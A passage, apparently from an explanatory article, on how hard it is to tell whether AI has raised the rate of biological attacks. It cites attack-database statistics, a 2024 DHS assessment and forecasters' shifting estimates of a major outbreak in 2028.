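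Even a complete record of attacks would be slow to show a change in their rate. The terrorism database that RAND's researchers cited lists 36 biological attacks in fifty years, or about two every three years. If AI had doubled that rate, there would be about three attacks in an average two-year period, but any given period would still have roughly a two-in-five chance of two or fewer. Attacks that kill many people are rarer still. The lack of a known case since 2023 is mildly reassuring about the recent past, but it can't show whether the risk has grown.

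Government assessments have been about what might happen. The Department of Homeland Security, which Biden had told to study the question, concluded in 2024 that AI tools might over time affect the means, accessibility or likelihood of a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. It did not base this conclusion on any particular plot.

Before the laboratory results came out, the median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, once the forecasters knew the results, the median was 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters also gave estimates for the case where a future trial found that 25 per cent of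 novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, and the median was 0.7 per cent.
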